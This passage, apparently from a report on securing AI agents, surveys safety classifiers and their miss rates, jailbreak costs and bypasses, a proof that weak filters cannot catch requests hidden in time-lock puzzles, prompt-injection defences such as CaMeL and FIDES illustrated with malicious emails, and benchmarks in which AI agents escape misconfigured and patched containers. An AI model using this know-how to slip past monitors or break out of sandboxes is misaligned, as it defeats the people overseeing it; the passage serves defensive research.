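How much each kind of error matters depends on how rare dangerous actions are. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, of which 10 are overeager. The first stage alone would miss fewer than one of the 10 on average, but it would also block about 850 harmless actions, so roughly 99% of its alarms would be false. Users would soon turn it off. Both stages together would block only 40 harmless actions, which users could tolerate, but they would miss about two of the 10 dangerous ones, more than twice as many as the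 first stage alone.

The 17% figure is also rough, since with 52 cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented to the action. For example, a user might ask the agent to "clean up" a proposed code change, and the classifier would take this as permission to overwrite the project's history.

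Auto mode seems weakest when requests are vague. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises an outside test that varied how specific the user's request was and how much damage the agent could do. Auto mode missed 81% of the dangerous actions. Of the 253 actions in the test, 93 never reached the classifier. This is a secondhand account of a small test designed to be difficult, so the 81% figure is weak evidence about ordinary use.

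### Compared with whom?

Whether 17% is acceptable depends on the alternative. Auto mode is probably worse than manual review for a person who checks every command carefully, as Anthropic admits, but few people do that. In a test described in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), Anthropic paid 1,053 testers to do coding work and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers caught it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands.

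Combining the testers' reviews with auto mode would have raised the total caught only from 89.0% to 89.6%, because the testers caught just six of the 116 commands that auto mode missed. Their catch rate also fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. However, the testers were not working on their own projects, and an engineer about to change a live database has more reason to pay attention. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

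Unlike tired people, classifiers can be improved using examples of attacks. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, spent two weeks writing attacks against auto mode. Anthropic used some of them to strengthen the classifier, and its miss rate on Apollo's attacks fell from 12% to 7%. On attacks that Anthropic never had access to, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught.

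When auto mode came out in March 2026, the software developer Willison remained unconvinced, arguing that protections that rely on AI are non-deterministic and that a sandbox that restricts files and network connections deserves more trust. The objection is really to the classifier's misses, which a reproducible classifier would have too. Anthropic accepts that auto mode will miss some things, and describes it as one layer inside a sandbox, not a substitute for it.

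### The withdrawal of Fable 5

A developer can also set the threshold so low that the classifier blocks requests that are probably harmless. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls this a safety margin. The margin is meant to ensure that a jailbreak that gets slightly past the boundary unlocks only harmless requests. Claude Fable 5, released on June 9, 2026, had an unusually wide safety margin for cybersecurity.

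Three days after the release, the US government barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and its less restricted counterpart, Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't check nationality, so it withdrew both models for everyone. According to Anthropic, the government issued the order because Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They had gotten the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* noted at the time that the government had published neither the order nor its reasons.

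Anthropic argued that the bypass had reached only into the safety margin. Every other model it tested could write the same demonstration, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. Fortune (2026) reported that the chief executive of a cybersecurity company, who had seen the research, also said it wasn't aimed at offensive use. The government lifted the controls on June 30, after Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

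The dispute was partly about what counts as a serious jailbreak. No model with classifiers can stay on the market if any bypass is grounds for withdrawing it. If only universal jailbreaks count, regulators need a way to assess how hard they are to find.

### What a jailbreak costs

One measure is how much money an attacker would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak, which *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) estimated for each of several leading models. The team, from the nonprofit research organisation FAR.AI, collected 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, most of them adapted from public sources, and combined them at random into 1,000 attacks. An experienced red-teamer put together another 500 by hand. An attack counted as universal if it worked on at least 75% of the 72 forbidden requests in any one of five areas, such as biology or cyberattacks.

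| Model | Universal among 1,000 random attacks | Universal among 500 expert attacks | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |

The differences are very large, and they matter because an attacker who fails against one model can try another. The $58 figure is an overestimate for an experienced attacker, since more than three quarters of the expert's attacks worked on Grok.

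*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's summary of the results, gives the $14,000 figure. Unlike the $58, it is a statistical lower bound on the cost of finding a working attack, which may not exist. If none of 1,000 random attacks works, the true share that would work could still be as high as 0.3% at 95% confidence. At that rate, an attacker would need about 330 tries on average. If the true share is zero, this kind of search would fail on any budget.

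But an attacker doesn't have to search this way. Timm and colleagues left out attacks that adapt to the model's responses, because running them at this scale would have cost too much. Such adaptive attacks beat all twelve defences in the study by Nasr and colleagues, and they appear to be the ones that still work on Anthropic's models. *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026) tested four families of automated attack on 7,826 harmful requests and found that adaptive attacks accounted for most of the successes, while fixed disguises hardly worked. That study counted individual requests, and most of them may lie outside the areas the classifiers guard most closely. Even so, it suggests that the leaderboard tested the best models against the kinds of attack they are most able to resist.

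The prices also assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's tools, and the team did not check whether the jailbroken answers were correct. The prices are more useful for ranking models than for budgeting an attack. FAR.AI calls the leaderboard a floor and says that passing it doesn't certify a model as secure.

### A bypass in every system

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures how much expert time it takes to jailbreak a model. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, states that the institute had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested, but that the effort required had risen sharply. Breaking one model's safeguards against biological misuse took 10 minutes with a publicly known technique, while breaking those of a model released six months later took more than seven hours and a newly invented attack.

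That protection covers only the subjects a developer chooses to defend. *State of Jailbreaks*, a 2025 talk by the institute's Xander Davies, reports that getting past the safeguards took five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. Smarter models aren't automatically better protected. Across the models in one competition, general capability accounted for less than 10% of the variation in resistance to attack. The institute thinks the effort a developer puts into its defences matters far more.

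In February 2026, UK AISI introduced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Fable 5 may be harder to jailbreak. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, UK AISI and other groups had spent thousands of hours in total attacking the model's safeguards, and none had found a universal jailbreak, though Anthropic expects that someone eventually will.

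The institute has also begun to question how people test monitors, which watch agents much as auto mode does. A case study it published in November 2026 found that the choice of attacks in a test can make a monitor look more reliable than the evidence warrants.

### Why a weaker filter cannot catch everything

Better training may keep pushing these costs up, but it can't always produce a filter that catches every harmful prompt. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) proved that for some models no such filter exists if it must use much less compute than the model and has no access to the model's internals. The proof assumes that the filter must let nearly all innocent prompts through, since otherwise it could just block everything.

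The proof uses time-lock puzzles, which are quick to make and slow to solve. In the standard version, the solver squares a number repeatedly, each time keeping only the remainder after dividing by n, the product of two secret primes. For example, if n is 77, which is 7 × 11, squaring 2 ten times in this way gives 16. Anyone who knows the two primes can skip the repeated squaring. They calculate (7 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 60, reduce the exponent 2¹⁰ = 1,024 to its remainder after division by 60, which is 4, and get 2⁴ = 16. With huge primes and billions of squarings, this shortcut is far faster. Extra computers don't help the solver, because each squaring needs the result of the one before.

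Suppose an attacker locks a harmful request inside such a puzzle. The locked request looks like random digits, and a filter could refuse any prompt that contains them. To hide the digits, the attacker can use a program that writes innocent prompts, choosing between possible words with random digits. If the program uses the locked request in place of those random digits, the resulting prompt reads like any other innocent one. A model built for the purpose can recover the digits, solve the puzzle and carry out the request. The filter doesn't have time to solve the puzzle, so it can't tell this prompt from a harmless one.

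All this assumes that time-lock puzzles exist, which cryptographers believe but have not proved. A quantum computer would break the standard version, but other candidates should survive one. Ball and colleagues also prove two versions of the result that apply to any filter running in polynomial time (the usual theoretical standard for a feasible computation), even a filter slower than the model. In the first, the model and the attacker share a secret key, and the proof assumes that one-way functions (easy to compute but hard to reverse) exist. In the second, the model has a public key, and the proof assumes that public-key encryption exists. Another theorem uses time-lock puzzles to show that filters on the model's output can also fail when it is extremely hard to work out whether an answer is harmful.

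The theorem shows that some models defeat every low-compute filter, but not that Claude or GPT is one of them, and a reader could object that nobody would build such a model. Ball and colleagues accept that their model is contrived, but they answer that contrived flaws can become real ones. In 2016, for example, thieves took more than $60 million from Ethereum smart contracts through a weakness that had looked like a theoretical curiosity. A milder form of the filtering problem is already plausible. UK AISI points out that an attacker could talk to a capable model in a language or code that a weaker monitor doesn't understand.

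The paper's theorems prove less than its title implies. They don't rule out a filter that catches 99% of the attacks people actually try, and they don't cover a filter as capable as the model. The main theorem also doesn't cover a probe like the one in Constitutional Classifiers++, because the probe has access to the model's activations. If the model decodes a hidden request, its activations may contain some trace of it, though the probe isn't guaranteed to recognise it.

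The theorems about filtering prompts also assume a huge variety of innocent prompts, among which a harmful one can go undetected. They don't apply to a system that accepts only 100 fixed commands, because it can compare each input with a list. Filtering outputs is easy whenever harm is easy to define and check, as when the firewall checks a packet's destination.

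## Rules checked outside the model before an agent acts

Ordinary code can easily block any payment above a limit, but a payment the user requested can look identical to one prompted by a malicious email. To tell them apart, the code needs information about where the request came from, which the model can't reliably provide.

CaMeL, a design that Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, avoids the problem by never showing untrusted text to the model that chooses the actions. It builds on Willison's 2023 proposal to split an agent into two models.

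### One email through CaMeL

Suppose someone in sales tells an agent, "Find the delivery date in Acme's latest email and send it to the warehouse." Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, describe how such a design works. The first model, the planner, works from the user's request and has no access to the mailbox. It writes a complete program before anything else happens. For this task, the program might be:

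```
email = latest_email(sender="Acme")
date  = ask("What is the delivery date?", email, answer_type=Date)
send_email(to="warehouse", body=date)
```

An interpreter, which is ordinary software, then runs the program line by line. The first line fetches the email and stores it in a variable. The interpreter tags the variable with where the text came from and who may read it.

The second line passes the email to the quarantined model, a separate model with no tools. In *SPA* (2026), a related design, the corresponding model receives only a question and some inputs, has no memory of the wider plan, and must return one piece of data in a format fixed in advance. In the example, the interpreter stores the answer and tags it as derived from Acme's email.

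Before the third line runs, the interpreter checks a policy, a short piece of code that examines the tags. A sensible policy for sending email would require that the recipient came from the user's request and is allowed to read the contents. The user named the warehouse, so if the warehouse is allowed to read Acme's emails, the message goes out. If the check fails, CaMeL can ask the user.

Suppose the email also contains a hidden instruction to forward the customer file to an outside address. The instruction may mislead the quarantined model, but that model can only return a date. The program has no line that forwards a file, and the email can't add one. The attacker can still supply a false date, so a truck may turn up on the wrong day.

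The policy check matters most when untrusted text supplies part of an action. If a user says "send our price list to the address in Acme's email", the program has to take the recipient from the email. An attacker who wrote that email couldn't make the program send a second message, but could change where the first one goes. The address carries a tag showing where it came from, so the policy check can block the message or ask the user about it.

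### What untrusted text can still do

If CaMeL's planner reads only trusted text, its interpreter and tags work correctly, and every action goes through the interpreter, then CaMeL guarantees that every tool call comes from the program the planner wrote and satisfies the policy. This guarantee doesn't depend on the quarantined model resisting attacks.

The first assumption fails when the user submits the attacker's instructions. In Anthropic's exercise with the pasted prompt, a CaMeL planner would have treated the attacker's prompt as the user's request and turned it into a program, leaving only the policy check to stop it.

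The guarantee also doesn't cover wrong answers. A malicious email can make the quarantined model write a misleading summary, which the interpreter will deliver to the user as planned. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* that CaMeL explicitly doesn't try to prevent this.

Secrets can leak through permitted values too. Suppose a program reads private notes and emails a customer "yes" if the notes contain approval for a discount and "no" otherwise. Both words are constants with clean tags, but the choice between them reveals something about the notes. Debenedetti's team demonstrated two side channels in its own system, CaMeL. CaMeL's stricter mode also tags a value with the conditions that led to it, which is meant to prevent leaks like the one in the yes-or-no example.

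Branches in a plan also give an attacker some control over the agent's actions. Foerster and colleagues adapted CaMeL to agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. They found that deceptive elements on a web page could mislead the quarantined model, making the program take a branch the attacker preferred. The agent could then end up on a malicious site even though every step it took was in the plan.

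### Labels for trust and secrecy

FIDES, which Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) at Microsoft present in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, gives every piece of data two labels. One records whether the data is trusted. Anything derived from a mixture of trusted and untrusted data counts as untrusted. The other lists who may read the data, and anything derived from two sources may be read only by people on both lists:

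{Ana, Ben, Carla} ∩ {Ben, Carla, Dev} = {Ben, Carla}.

The software applies two rules to these labels. An action with real consequences may go ahead only if the decision to take it is based on trusted data. Data may be sent only if every recipient is on that data's list of readers. A company can require either rule or both for a given tool.

In FIDES, the planner chooses one tool call at a time, whereas CaMeL needs a complete program at the start. The software hides untrusted results in variables. The planner can pass a variable to a tool without seeing its contents, or have a quarantined model answer questions about it. It can also open the variable and read the text, but its whole context then becomes untrusted. A malicious email can influence the planner at that point, but the software blocks any later call to a dangerous tool, because those calls require a trusted decision.

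Giving the planner a short answer about a text can be a compromise between hiding the text and showing all of it. If the user asks, "Check my last three emails for a meeting request and put it in my calendar," the plan depends on whether there is a request. The quarantined model returns yes or no, which gives an attacker at most one bit of influence over the planner, and this may be acceptable under the policy. A second query puts the meeting's details into a variable, which goes straight to the calendar tool. An attacker can still create a fake meeting, but the email's wording never reaches the planner.

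The formal guarantee for secrets covers only data that flows directly into a call, so an observer can still infer information from which calls the agent makes and when. Costa and colleagues accepted this gap because closing it would essentially mean banning every publicly visible action after the agent has read a secret.

AgentDojo is a benchmark of 97 tasks in simulated office, travel, banking and Slack environments, with injections planted in the data. In tests using GPT-4o, 152 injections succeeded against an ordinary agent. FIDES with its policy checks turned off still hid the text, which reduced the number to 21. Turning on the checks, which provide the guarantee, reduced it to zero.

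### When the email decides the task

Some requests can't become a fixed program. "Take care of what the caterer's email asks for" leaves the choice of actions to the email. *Trident* handles such tasks by limiting how much the planner can learn from untrusted text. The planner never reads the email, but it can ask questions with a fixed set of possible answers. A yes-or-no answer costs one bit and a choice among eight options costs three. The monitor charges these bits to one budget, β, and charges signals such as a refused call to another, σ. With everything else held fixed, an attacker can select among at most

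2^(β + σ)

observable sequences of events. If the budgets add up to four bits, that is 16 sequences. The formula doesn't limit how bad any of them could be, so each call must also pass a policy.

On its own benchmark of 45 tasks that require reading untrusted data, Trident completed 54% to 74% of tasks under attack, depending on the model. No tested attack succeeded when a person handled the approvals. But according to the paper, no policy can always distinguish what the user intended from what an attacker wants for a request like "Do what Jane's email says".

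Planning ahead is also harder for agents that operate a screen, because the program has to handle every possible pop-up and failed click. In Foerster and colleagues' tests, the average program for these agents had 213 lines and about 40 branches, compared with 52 lines and about four branches on AgentDojo. The design kept at most 57% of the performance of frontier models.

### The cost in completed tasks

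Narisetty and colleagues report that CaMeL solved 77% of AgentDojo tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and used about 2.8 times as many input tokens and 2.7 times as many output tokens.

FIDES paid more, at least with GPT-4o. These are the percentages of tasks completed when nobody was attacking.

| | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no checks | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
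| Ordinary agent, with checks | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES, with checks | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

Costa and colleagues report that FIDES completes 8% more tasks than a basic agent under the same checks. But it completes fewer tasks than an agent with no checks, averaging 50% across the four columns compared with 84%.

Part of this loss comes from the model's trouble with variables, which a stronger model reduces. With OpenAI's o1, FIDES's lead over the basic agent with checks grew to 16%. Other failures are intentional, since many of the banking tasks tell the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the policy is designed to prevent. CaMeL's figures come from a different model, o3, so they don't show that CaMeL is the more useful design.

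### Counting approvals instead

Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues argue in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) that task completion is an unfair measure. Many real agents ask a person before they do anything consequential. Scores for undefended agents don't count those interruptions, while FIDES is normally scored as if nobody were available to approve anything.

The February 2026 paper therefore measures how many approvals an agent needs and what share of tasks it completes with at most k approvals per task. An agent without labels needs approval for every consequential call, while one with labels needs it only when a call fails the policy check. The results below are for OpenAI's o3-mini on AgentDojo.

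| Agent | Approvals across completed tasks | Tasks completed without any |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 48.2 | 24.3% |
| Ordinary agent with label checks | 32.4 | 35.5% |
| FIDES | 18.8 | 50.1% |
| Prudentia | about 17 | 59.1% |

Prudentia, the team's own design, is FIDES with a planner that takes the rules into account to avoid breaking them. With another model, o4-mini, it cut approvals from 36.8 with FIDES to 19.2, but completed slightly fewer tasks (73.2% against 75.7%).

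Prudentia can also ask the user to endorse a whole document, so that one endorsement replaces ten separate approvals for an email containing ten errands. This helps because people pay less attention with each prompt, but it also makes each decision riskier. If the user endorses an email without noticing an injection in it, the agent can act on the injection without asking again.

These numbers are measured against an agent without labels that is assumed to ask for approval every time, so they make FIDES and Prudentia look better than they would against products that let a classifier decide most approvals. They also come from runs without attacks, in which the simulated user always agrees. Labels only replace approvals that protect against attackers. Kolluri and colleagues acknowledge that a policy check won't catch an agent that has misunderstood the user.

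### An attacker who knows the rules

Nasr and colleagues broke twelve defences that had looked nearly perfect against fixed attacks. Narisetty and colleagues warn that researchers have mostly used fixed attacks to test rule-based defences too. In June 2026 they tested one of these defences, Progent, with an adaptive attack. Progent checks each tool call against rules that a language model writes and can revise during the task. The attack tried to get that model to permit a malicious action.

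Progent reduced the success rate of standard injections from 25.8% to 4.2%, and the adaptive attack succeeded only 2.6% of the time. But Progent also reduced the share of tasks completed under standard attacks from 45% to 27%, and the agent made about 15 times as many model calls.

This is encouraging but weak evidence. The team used one handwritten attack on a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, which ignored every injection in the office tasks even without a defence. The attack's disguise also seems to have made the agent less likely to obey it. The team didn't test CaMeL or FIDES, or try attacks that use only permitted actions. Those attacks would be more revealing, because a cleverly worded email can't add a line to a CaMeL program, so an attacker would do better to look for a loose policy, a wrong label or a side channel.

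### Security compared with an agent that never obeys

Proofs about such systems need a definition of a leak. The obvious definition, that a leak is anything an outsider receives that depends on the user's data, is too strict. If a user wants an assistant to send their calendar to anyone who emails a meeting request, this definition would still count that as a leak.

*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) defines security by whether an injection lets an attacker learn more about the user's secrets. The definition compares the real agent with a reference agent that has the same plan and monitor, but whose model never obeys untrusted text. The real agent is relatively secure if, whenever an attacker can tell two possible values of the secrets apart by watching it, some input would also let the attacker tell them apart by watching the reference agent.

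An injected instruction to send the user's calendar reveals nothing extra, because a genuine meeting request would have revealed the same calendar. An injection that extracts a password reset code is a leak, because no email would make the reference agent send the code.

Dongol's main theorem covers a monitor that revokes tools when the agent first reads untrusted content. If the monitor permanently revokes every tool that an injection could call, every plan is relatively secure. The theorem assumes that each injection triggers a single call, that when the model obeys an injection doesn't depend on the secrets, and that the attacker sees the content and order of messages but not their timing. The proof assistant Isabelle checked this theorem and the verdicts on 25 small example agents, in about 31,600 lines of proof.

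The results for CaMeL-style tags are mixed. In one example, the tags stop every leak whatever the quarantined model does, but only because they also block the legitimate reply. In another, the plan branches on the quarantined model's answer and leaks a secret even though every message passes the check. This is another yes-or-no leak, and Dongol didn't analyse the stricter mode meant to prevent it. The examples also show that a user should approve an email's exact text, because if the approval covers whatever email comes next, an injection can use it to send a different email first.

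Relative security doesn't require an agent to be useful, since a monitor that refuses every action satisfies it. It doesn't cover sabotage either, because an injection that deletes files may reveal nothing. It can also allow serious disclosures. Suppose a service tells people whether a guessed PIN is right, and an injection makes the agent send the whole PIN. For any two PINs, some guess would have told them apart, so sending the PIN isn't a new leak under the definition. Dongol gives a stricter version that rejects this case.

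### Who writes the policy

All these designs seem to move the fallible judgement to the person or model that decides who may receive an email and which sources are trusted. *ToolGuardian* (2026), which checks tool calls against logical rules, concedes that "determinism is not the same as correctness." If a rule allows any payment up to $5,000, the monitor will always approve three payments of $4,000, even if the limit was meant to apply to the total.

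Rules that check one call at a time are especially prone to missing multi-step attacks. *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (2026) found that such rules missed 4 of 12 of these attacks even with a perfect policy writer. Trident's policies can use a record of earlier calls to limit the number or order of calls, but someone still has to think of each limit.

Labels also depend on judgement. A company might mark its calendar as trusted and forget that outsiders can send invitations to it. Narisetty and colleagues consider label assignment the approach's weakest point, and note that the deployed version of FIDES treats a missing label as trusted.

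Some rules, such as one against sending out confidential messages, have to rely on a classifier. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* gives an example with two messages that a classifier rates 45% and 25% likely to be sensitive. A monitor that acts only on ratings above 50% treats both as harmless. But the chance that at least one is sensitive would be about 59% if the two were independent, and could be as high as 70% if they weren't. The paper's monitor calculates an upper limit on the overall risk and blocks the call if that limit is too high. The limit is sound only if attackers can't make the classifier fail more often than it did in testing, which is a strong assumption given how well adaptive attacks have worked.

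Writing a policy still requires judgement, but if someone writes it before the agent opens any untrusted text, an attacker's email can't influence it. People can also read, test and reuse the policy. Progent loses part of this advantage because it lets a model revise the rules after seeing tool results.

A model can still do much of the rule writing. In *LLM Agent Capabilities Should Follow Task Intent and Context Source* (Zheng, Zhang and Mao, 2026), a model drafts short-lived permissions for each task, and ordinary code validates them before they take effect. For agents that use a browser, *CELLMATE* (Meng, Feng and colleagues, 2025) proposes that website developers write the policies and the model only choose among them. Leading models did this with over 94% accuracy. A rule about clicks would be meaningless because clicking the same spot on the screen can open an email or delete it, so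 CELLMATE enforces the policies on the requests that the browser sends to the website.

Trident limits the damage a bad choice can do. An administrator writes a root policy that neither the user nor any model can exceed. A separate model then writes a narrower policy for the task, using only the root policy, the user's request and the tool descriptions. In the paper's version of the caterer example, the task policy allows one payment of at most $5,000, to an account in the company's own vendor records. A malicious email can inflate the bill up to that limit or name a different vendor on file, but it can't send the money to an account outside those records. Unless the user approves something further, the worst the email can do with that permission is make the company pay one of its own suppliers $5,000 it doesn't owe.

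## Containers and operating-system sandboxes

A limit on payments is easy to enforce because a payment tool does only one thing. But a shell tool runs any program the agent writes, and a monitor that reads the program beforehand can't always predict what it will do. The operating system can check each action the program attempts as it runs.

### The kernel and its system calls

The kernel is the part of the operating system that controls the hardware, and through it the files, network connections and running programs. It runs in a processor mode with full access to the machine. All other programs run in a restricted mode, where they can calculate and use their own memory but can't access the disk or the network card. To do anything more, a program has to make a system call. It loads a number that identifies the request, along with any arguments, and executes an instruction that hands control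 to the kernel. The kernel checks whether the request is allowed, carries it out or returns an error, and then the program continues.

To read the customer file, the sales agent's script first makes a system call to open it, and the kernel checks whether the script's user has permission. The script then needs another call to read the contents, and more calls to open a connection and send them anywhere. A program that couldn't make any system calls could still calculate, but apart from side channels (leaks through timing, power use or other physical effects) it couldn't affect anything outside its own memory.

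The kernel is therefore the natural place for Anderson's reference monitor, but it is too large to meet his condition about size. Anderson worried about operating systems with 100,000 instructions. Linux has more than 300 system calls and tens of millions of lines of code, although no single machine runs all of it. A flaw in the code behind any one call may let a program take over the kernel and bypass its permission checks.

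### Containers, filters and gVisor

A container is a sandbox whose programs share the host machine's kernel. The kernel gives those programs their own directory tree, list of running programs and set of network connections. If nobody has put the customer file in the container's directory tree, a script that tries to open it gets a "no such file" error. Other settings cap the container's memory and processor time, and remove individual administrator powers. These restrictions limit what a system call can reach, but the calls still go to the host's kernel, so a kernel flaw can expose the host and every other container on it.

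A system-call filter, called seccomp on Linux, blocks whole types of request from a program to the kernel. Before carrying out a call, the kernel checks the call's number and arguments against a list of rules, then allows the call, returns an error or stops the program. The program can't remove the filter, and any program it starts inherits it.

This check is exact but crude. When a script asks to open a file, it passes the memory address of the file's name, and the filter can't read what is stored there. The filter can therefore forbid opening files altogether, but it can't block only the customer file. Filters are more useful for reducing the attack surface, the set of interfaces through which a confined program can send input to whatever confines it. If the filter forbids a call, the script can't use that call to reach a flaw in the code behind it. Docker, the best-known container software,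 blocks a few dozen rarely needed calls by default.

gVisor, which Google developed, puts a substitute kernel between the script and the host. The substitute is an ordinary program that imitates Linux. It intercepts the script's system calls and handles as many as it can by itself, with its own record of open files and its own networking code. When it needs the host, it uses a much smaller set of calls, and a seccomp filter blocks the rest. An attacker who finds a flaw in gVisor usually gains control only of a program that is itself confined, and needs a second flaw to get from there to the host. The disadvantages are that intercepted calls take longer and some programs need Linux features that gVisor doesn't have.

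| Sandbox | What handles the script's system calls | What must work |
|---|---|---|
| Container | The host's kernel | Hardware, host kernel, container software and its settings |
| Container with a filter | The host's kernel, for permitted calls only | The same, plus the filter, but flaws behind forbidden calls are harder to reach |
| gVisor | gVisor's substitute kernel | Hardware, gVisor and its settings, and the parts of the host kernel that gVisor uses |

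The host's kernel is in the trusted computing base in all three rows, but the rows differ in how much of the kernel a hostile script can reach.

### Two sandboxes at Anthropic

Claude runs code in the claude.ai chat product inside a gVisor container on Anthropic's servers. Files last only for the session, and the code can't touch the user's computer. The sandbox mainly protects Anthropic's own systems, and its customers from each other. Before launch, the engineers spent most of their review on the parts they had built around gVisor, reasoning that gVisor and seccomp had already survived years of attacks by capable people. Anthropic reports that the standard components have been dependable across its products and that the failures came from its own additions.

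Claude Code has to work with the user's files on the user's computer. Its sandbox uses Seatbelt, which comes with macOS, or bubblewrap, which runs on Linux. Commands inside the sandbox can read files but write only within the project folder, and they have no network access by default. This sandbox let Anthropic cut permission prompts by 84%.

Under these defaults, an agent tricked into stealing cloud credentials, as in Anthropic's February exercise, might still read them, but its commands couldn't send them anywhere. That guarantee holds only if the kernel works, the rules are right, and the command runs inside the sandbox. The last condition is the weakest, because a part of Claude Code outside the sandbox decides for each command whether to apply it. A persuasive injection or a tired user's click can get a command run without the sandbox.

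### Misconfigured containers

When one of these sandboxes fails, the cause is usually a kernel flaw, a setting that permits too much, or a program outside the sandbox that trusts something the agent produced. Permissive settings are the easiest for an agent to exploit.

*Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026), from the University of Oxford and the UK's AI Security Institute, tests whether AI agents can break out of containers. Its benchmark, SandboxEscapeBench, has 18 tasks, each of which puts an agent in a container with a known weakness that the researchers added. The agent is told that it is in a container and should get out, but not what the weakness is. To succeed, it has to read a secret string stored outside the container. The container runs inside a virtual machine, so an agent that gets out is still confined.

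The easier tasks use mistakes that developers really make, such as starting a container in "privileged" mode, which removes most of its restrictions, or giving it access to Docker's control channel, which effectively gives it control of the host. The best models usually escaped in these tasks. Across all 18 tasks, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded in about half of their runs, and many runs cost around a dollar. GPT-5.2 succeeded in only 27%, but it gave up early in 92% of its failures, so its low score may reflect a lack of persistence more than a lack of skill.

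The agents also found four escape routes the team had not intended, two of which used default login credentials the team had left on the virtual machine. AISI's summary, *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?*, treats this as a sign of how easily gaps appear even when security-conscious people design the setup. The security company Sysdig has observed a real AI-driven attack that used a similar gap, an exposed Docker control channel, to escape a container and then read credentials on the host.

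Help Net Security's *AI agents escape significantly less once you close the door* (2026) describes the results of a test by another security company, Escape, which sponsored the article and employs its author as a research scientist. Escape put agents built on four Claude models into 11 containers, nine of them misconfigured. The other two had no known weakness. One was a carefully locked-down container using runc, the standard program for starting containers, and the other was the same container under gVisor.

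Opus 5, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5 all escaped from the first eight misconfigured containers, and Opus 5.5 also escaped from the ninth. The cheapest model, Haiku, escaped from five, each in under four minutes and for less than 30 cents. No model escaped from either locked-down container.

This is good evidence that configuration matters, but much weaker evidence that a locked-down container is safe. Most of the 63 runs were against the misconfigured containers. Opus 5 tried the locked-down pair three times. If the other models tried each of them once, the pair withstood 12 attempts, which is compatible with a true escape rate as high as 22% at 95% confidence. Each attempt also had a budget of $2. Marchand and colleagues found that success rose steadily with the number of tokens an agent could use, so agents that failed on this budget might succeed with a larger one.

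### Flaws in the kernel

Even a perfectly configured sandbox can fail if the kernel has a flaw that the script can reach. The harder tasks in SandboxEscapeBench use known flaws in the kernel and in container software. In the first round of tests, GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 solved 40% of the tasks at difficulty level 3 out of 5, and no model solved any at level 4 or 5. The institute thinks tasks at those two levels would take an experienced professional an hour or two.

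That changed within months, when Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, escaped from each of the 18 containers at least once in five attempts. It had 40 times as many tokens per run as the earlier models, so the comparison exaggerates the improvement in the model itself. But only 14 of its runs failed, and in all 14 the sandbox had stopped responding, typically because the agent had crashed it during an attack. Marchand and colleagues reasonably count a crash as a failure, since in real use it would stop the agent and attract attention.

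All these flaws were already public and fixed in up-to-date systems, so the benchmark measures only whether agents can exploit unpatched machines. Many machines are unpatched, however. *AI Code Sandboxes* (2026), a comparison of products for running AI-written code, found that the makers of the underlying container and virtual-machine software usually had a fix ready when a flaw became public. The products built on that software took from no time to more than 471 days to adopt the fix, and some didn't disclose enough to tell how long they took.

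The delay is more dangerous when the attacker is an agent, because a published security notice hints at which flaw may be present. In another of Marchand's tests, telling Opus 4.5 which flaw was present roughly doubled its success on hard tasks.

Installing patches promptly doesn't protect against a flaw that nobody has reported. According to Help Net Security, the Chinese company Tencent used a team of AI agents to help find a flaw that had been in the Linux kernel for about nine years, which it reported earlier in 2026. The flaw could give an ordinary user full control of the machine. On four of the five versions of Linux that Tencent tested, ordinary users could reach the flaw only because the settings gave every user access to a device that few needed.

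The UK's National Cyber Security Centre advises against relying on a shared kernel as a strong boundary. Marchand and colleagues report that it recommends at least a virtual machine, with a container inside it to remove unnecessary privileges. A virtual machine has its own kernel, but an agent described in Dinaburg's *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* (2026) escaped from one three times. A separate kernel also doesn't do a container's other jobs. Red Hat's *Why your AI agent needs two sandboxes* (2026) contrasts a policy sandbox on a shared kernel, which can stop data from leaving but not a kernel exploit, with a small virtual machine, which can contain the exploit but doesn't filter network traffic. Red Hat sells such products, but the distinction follows from how the two sandboxes work.

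### Mythos Preview gets out

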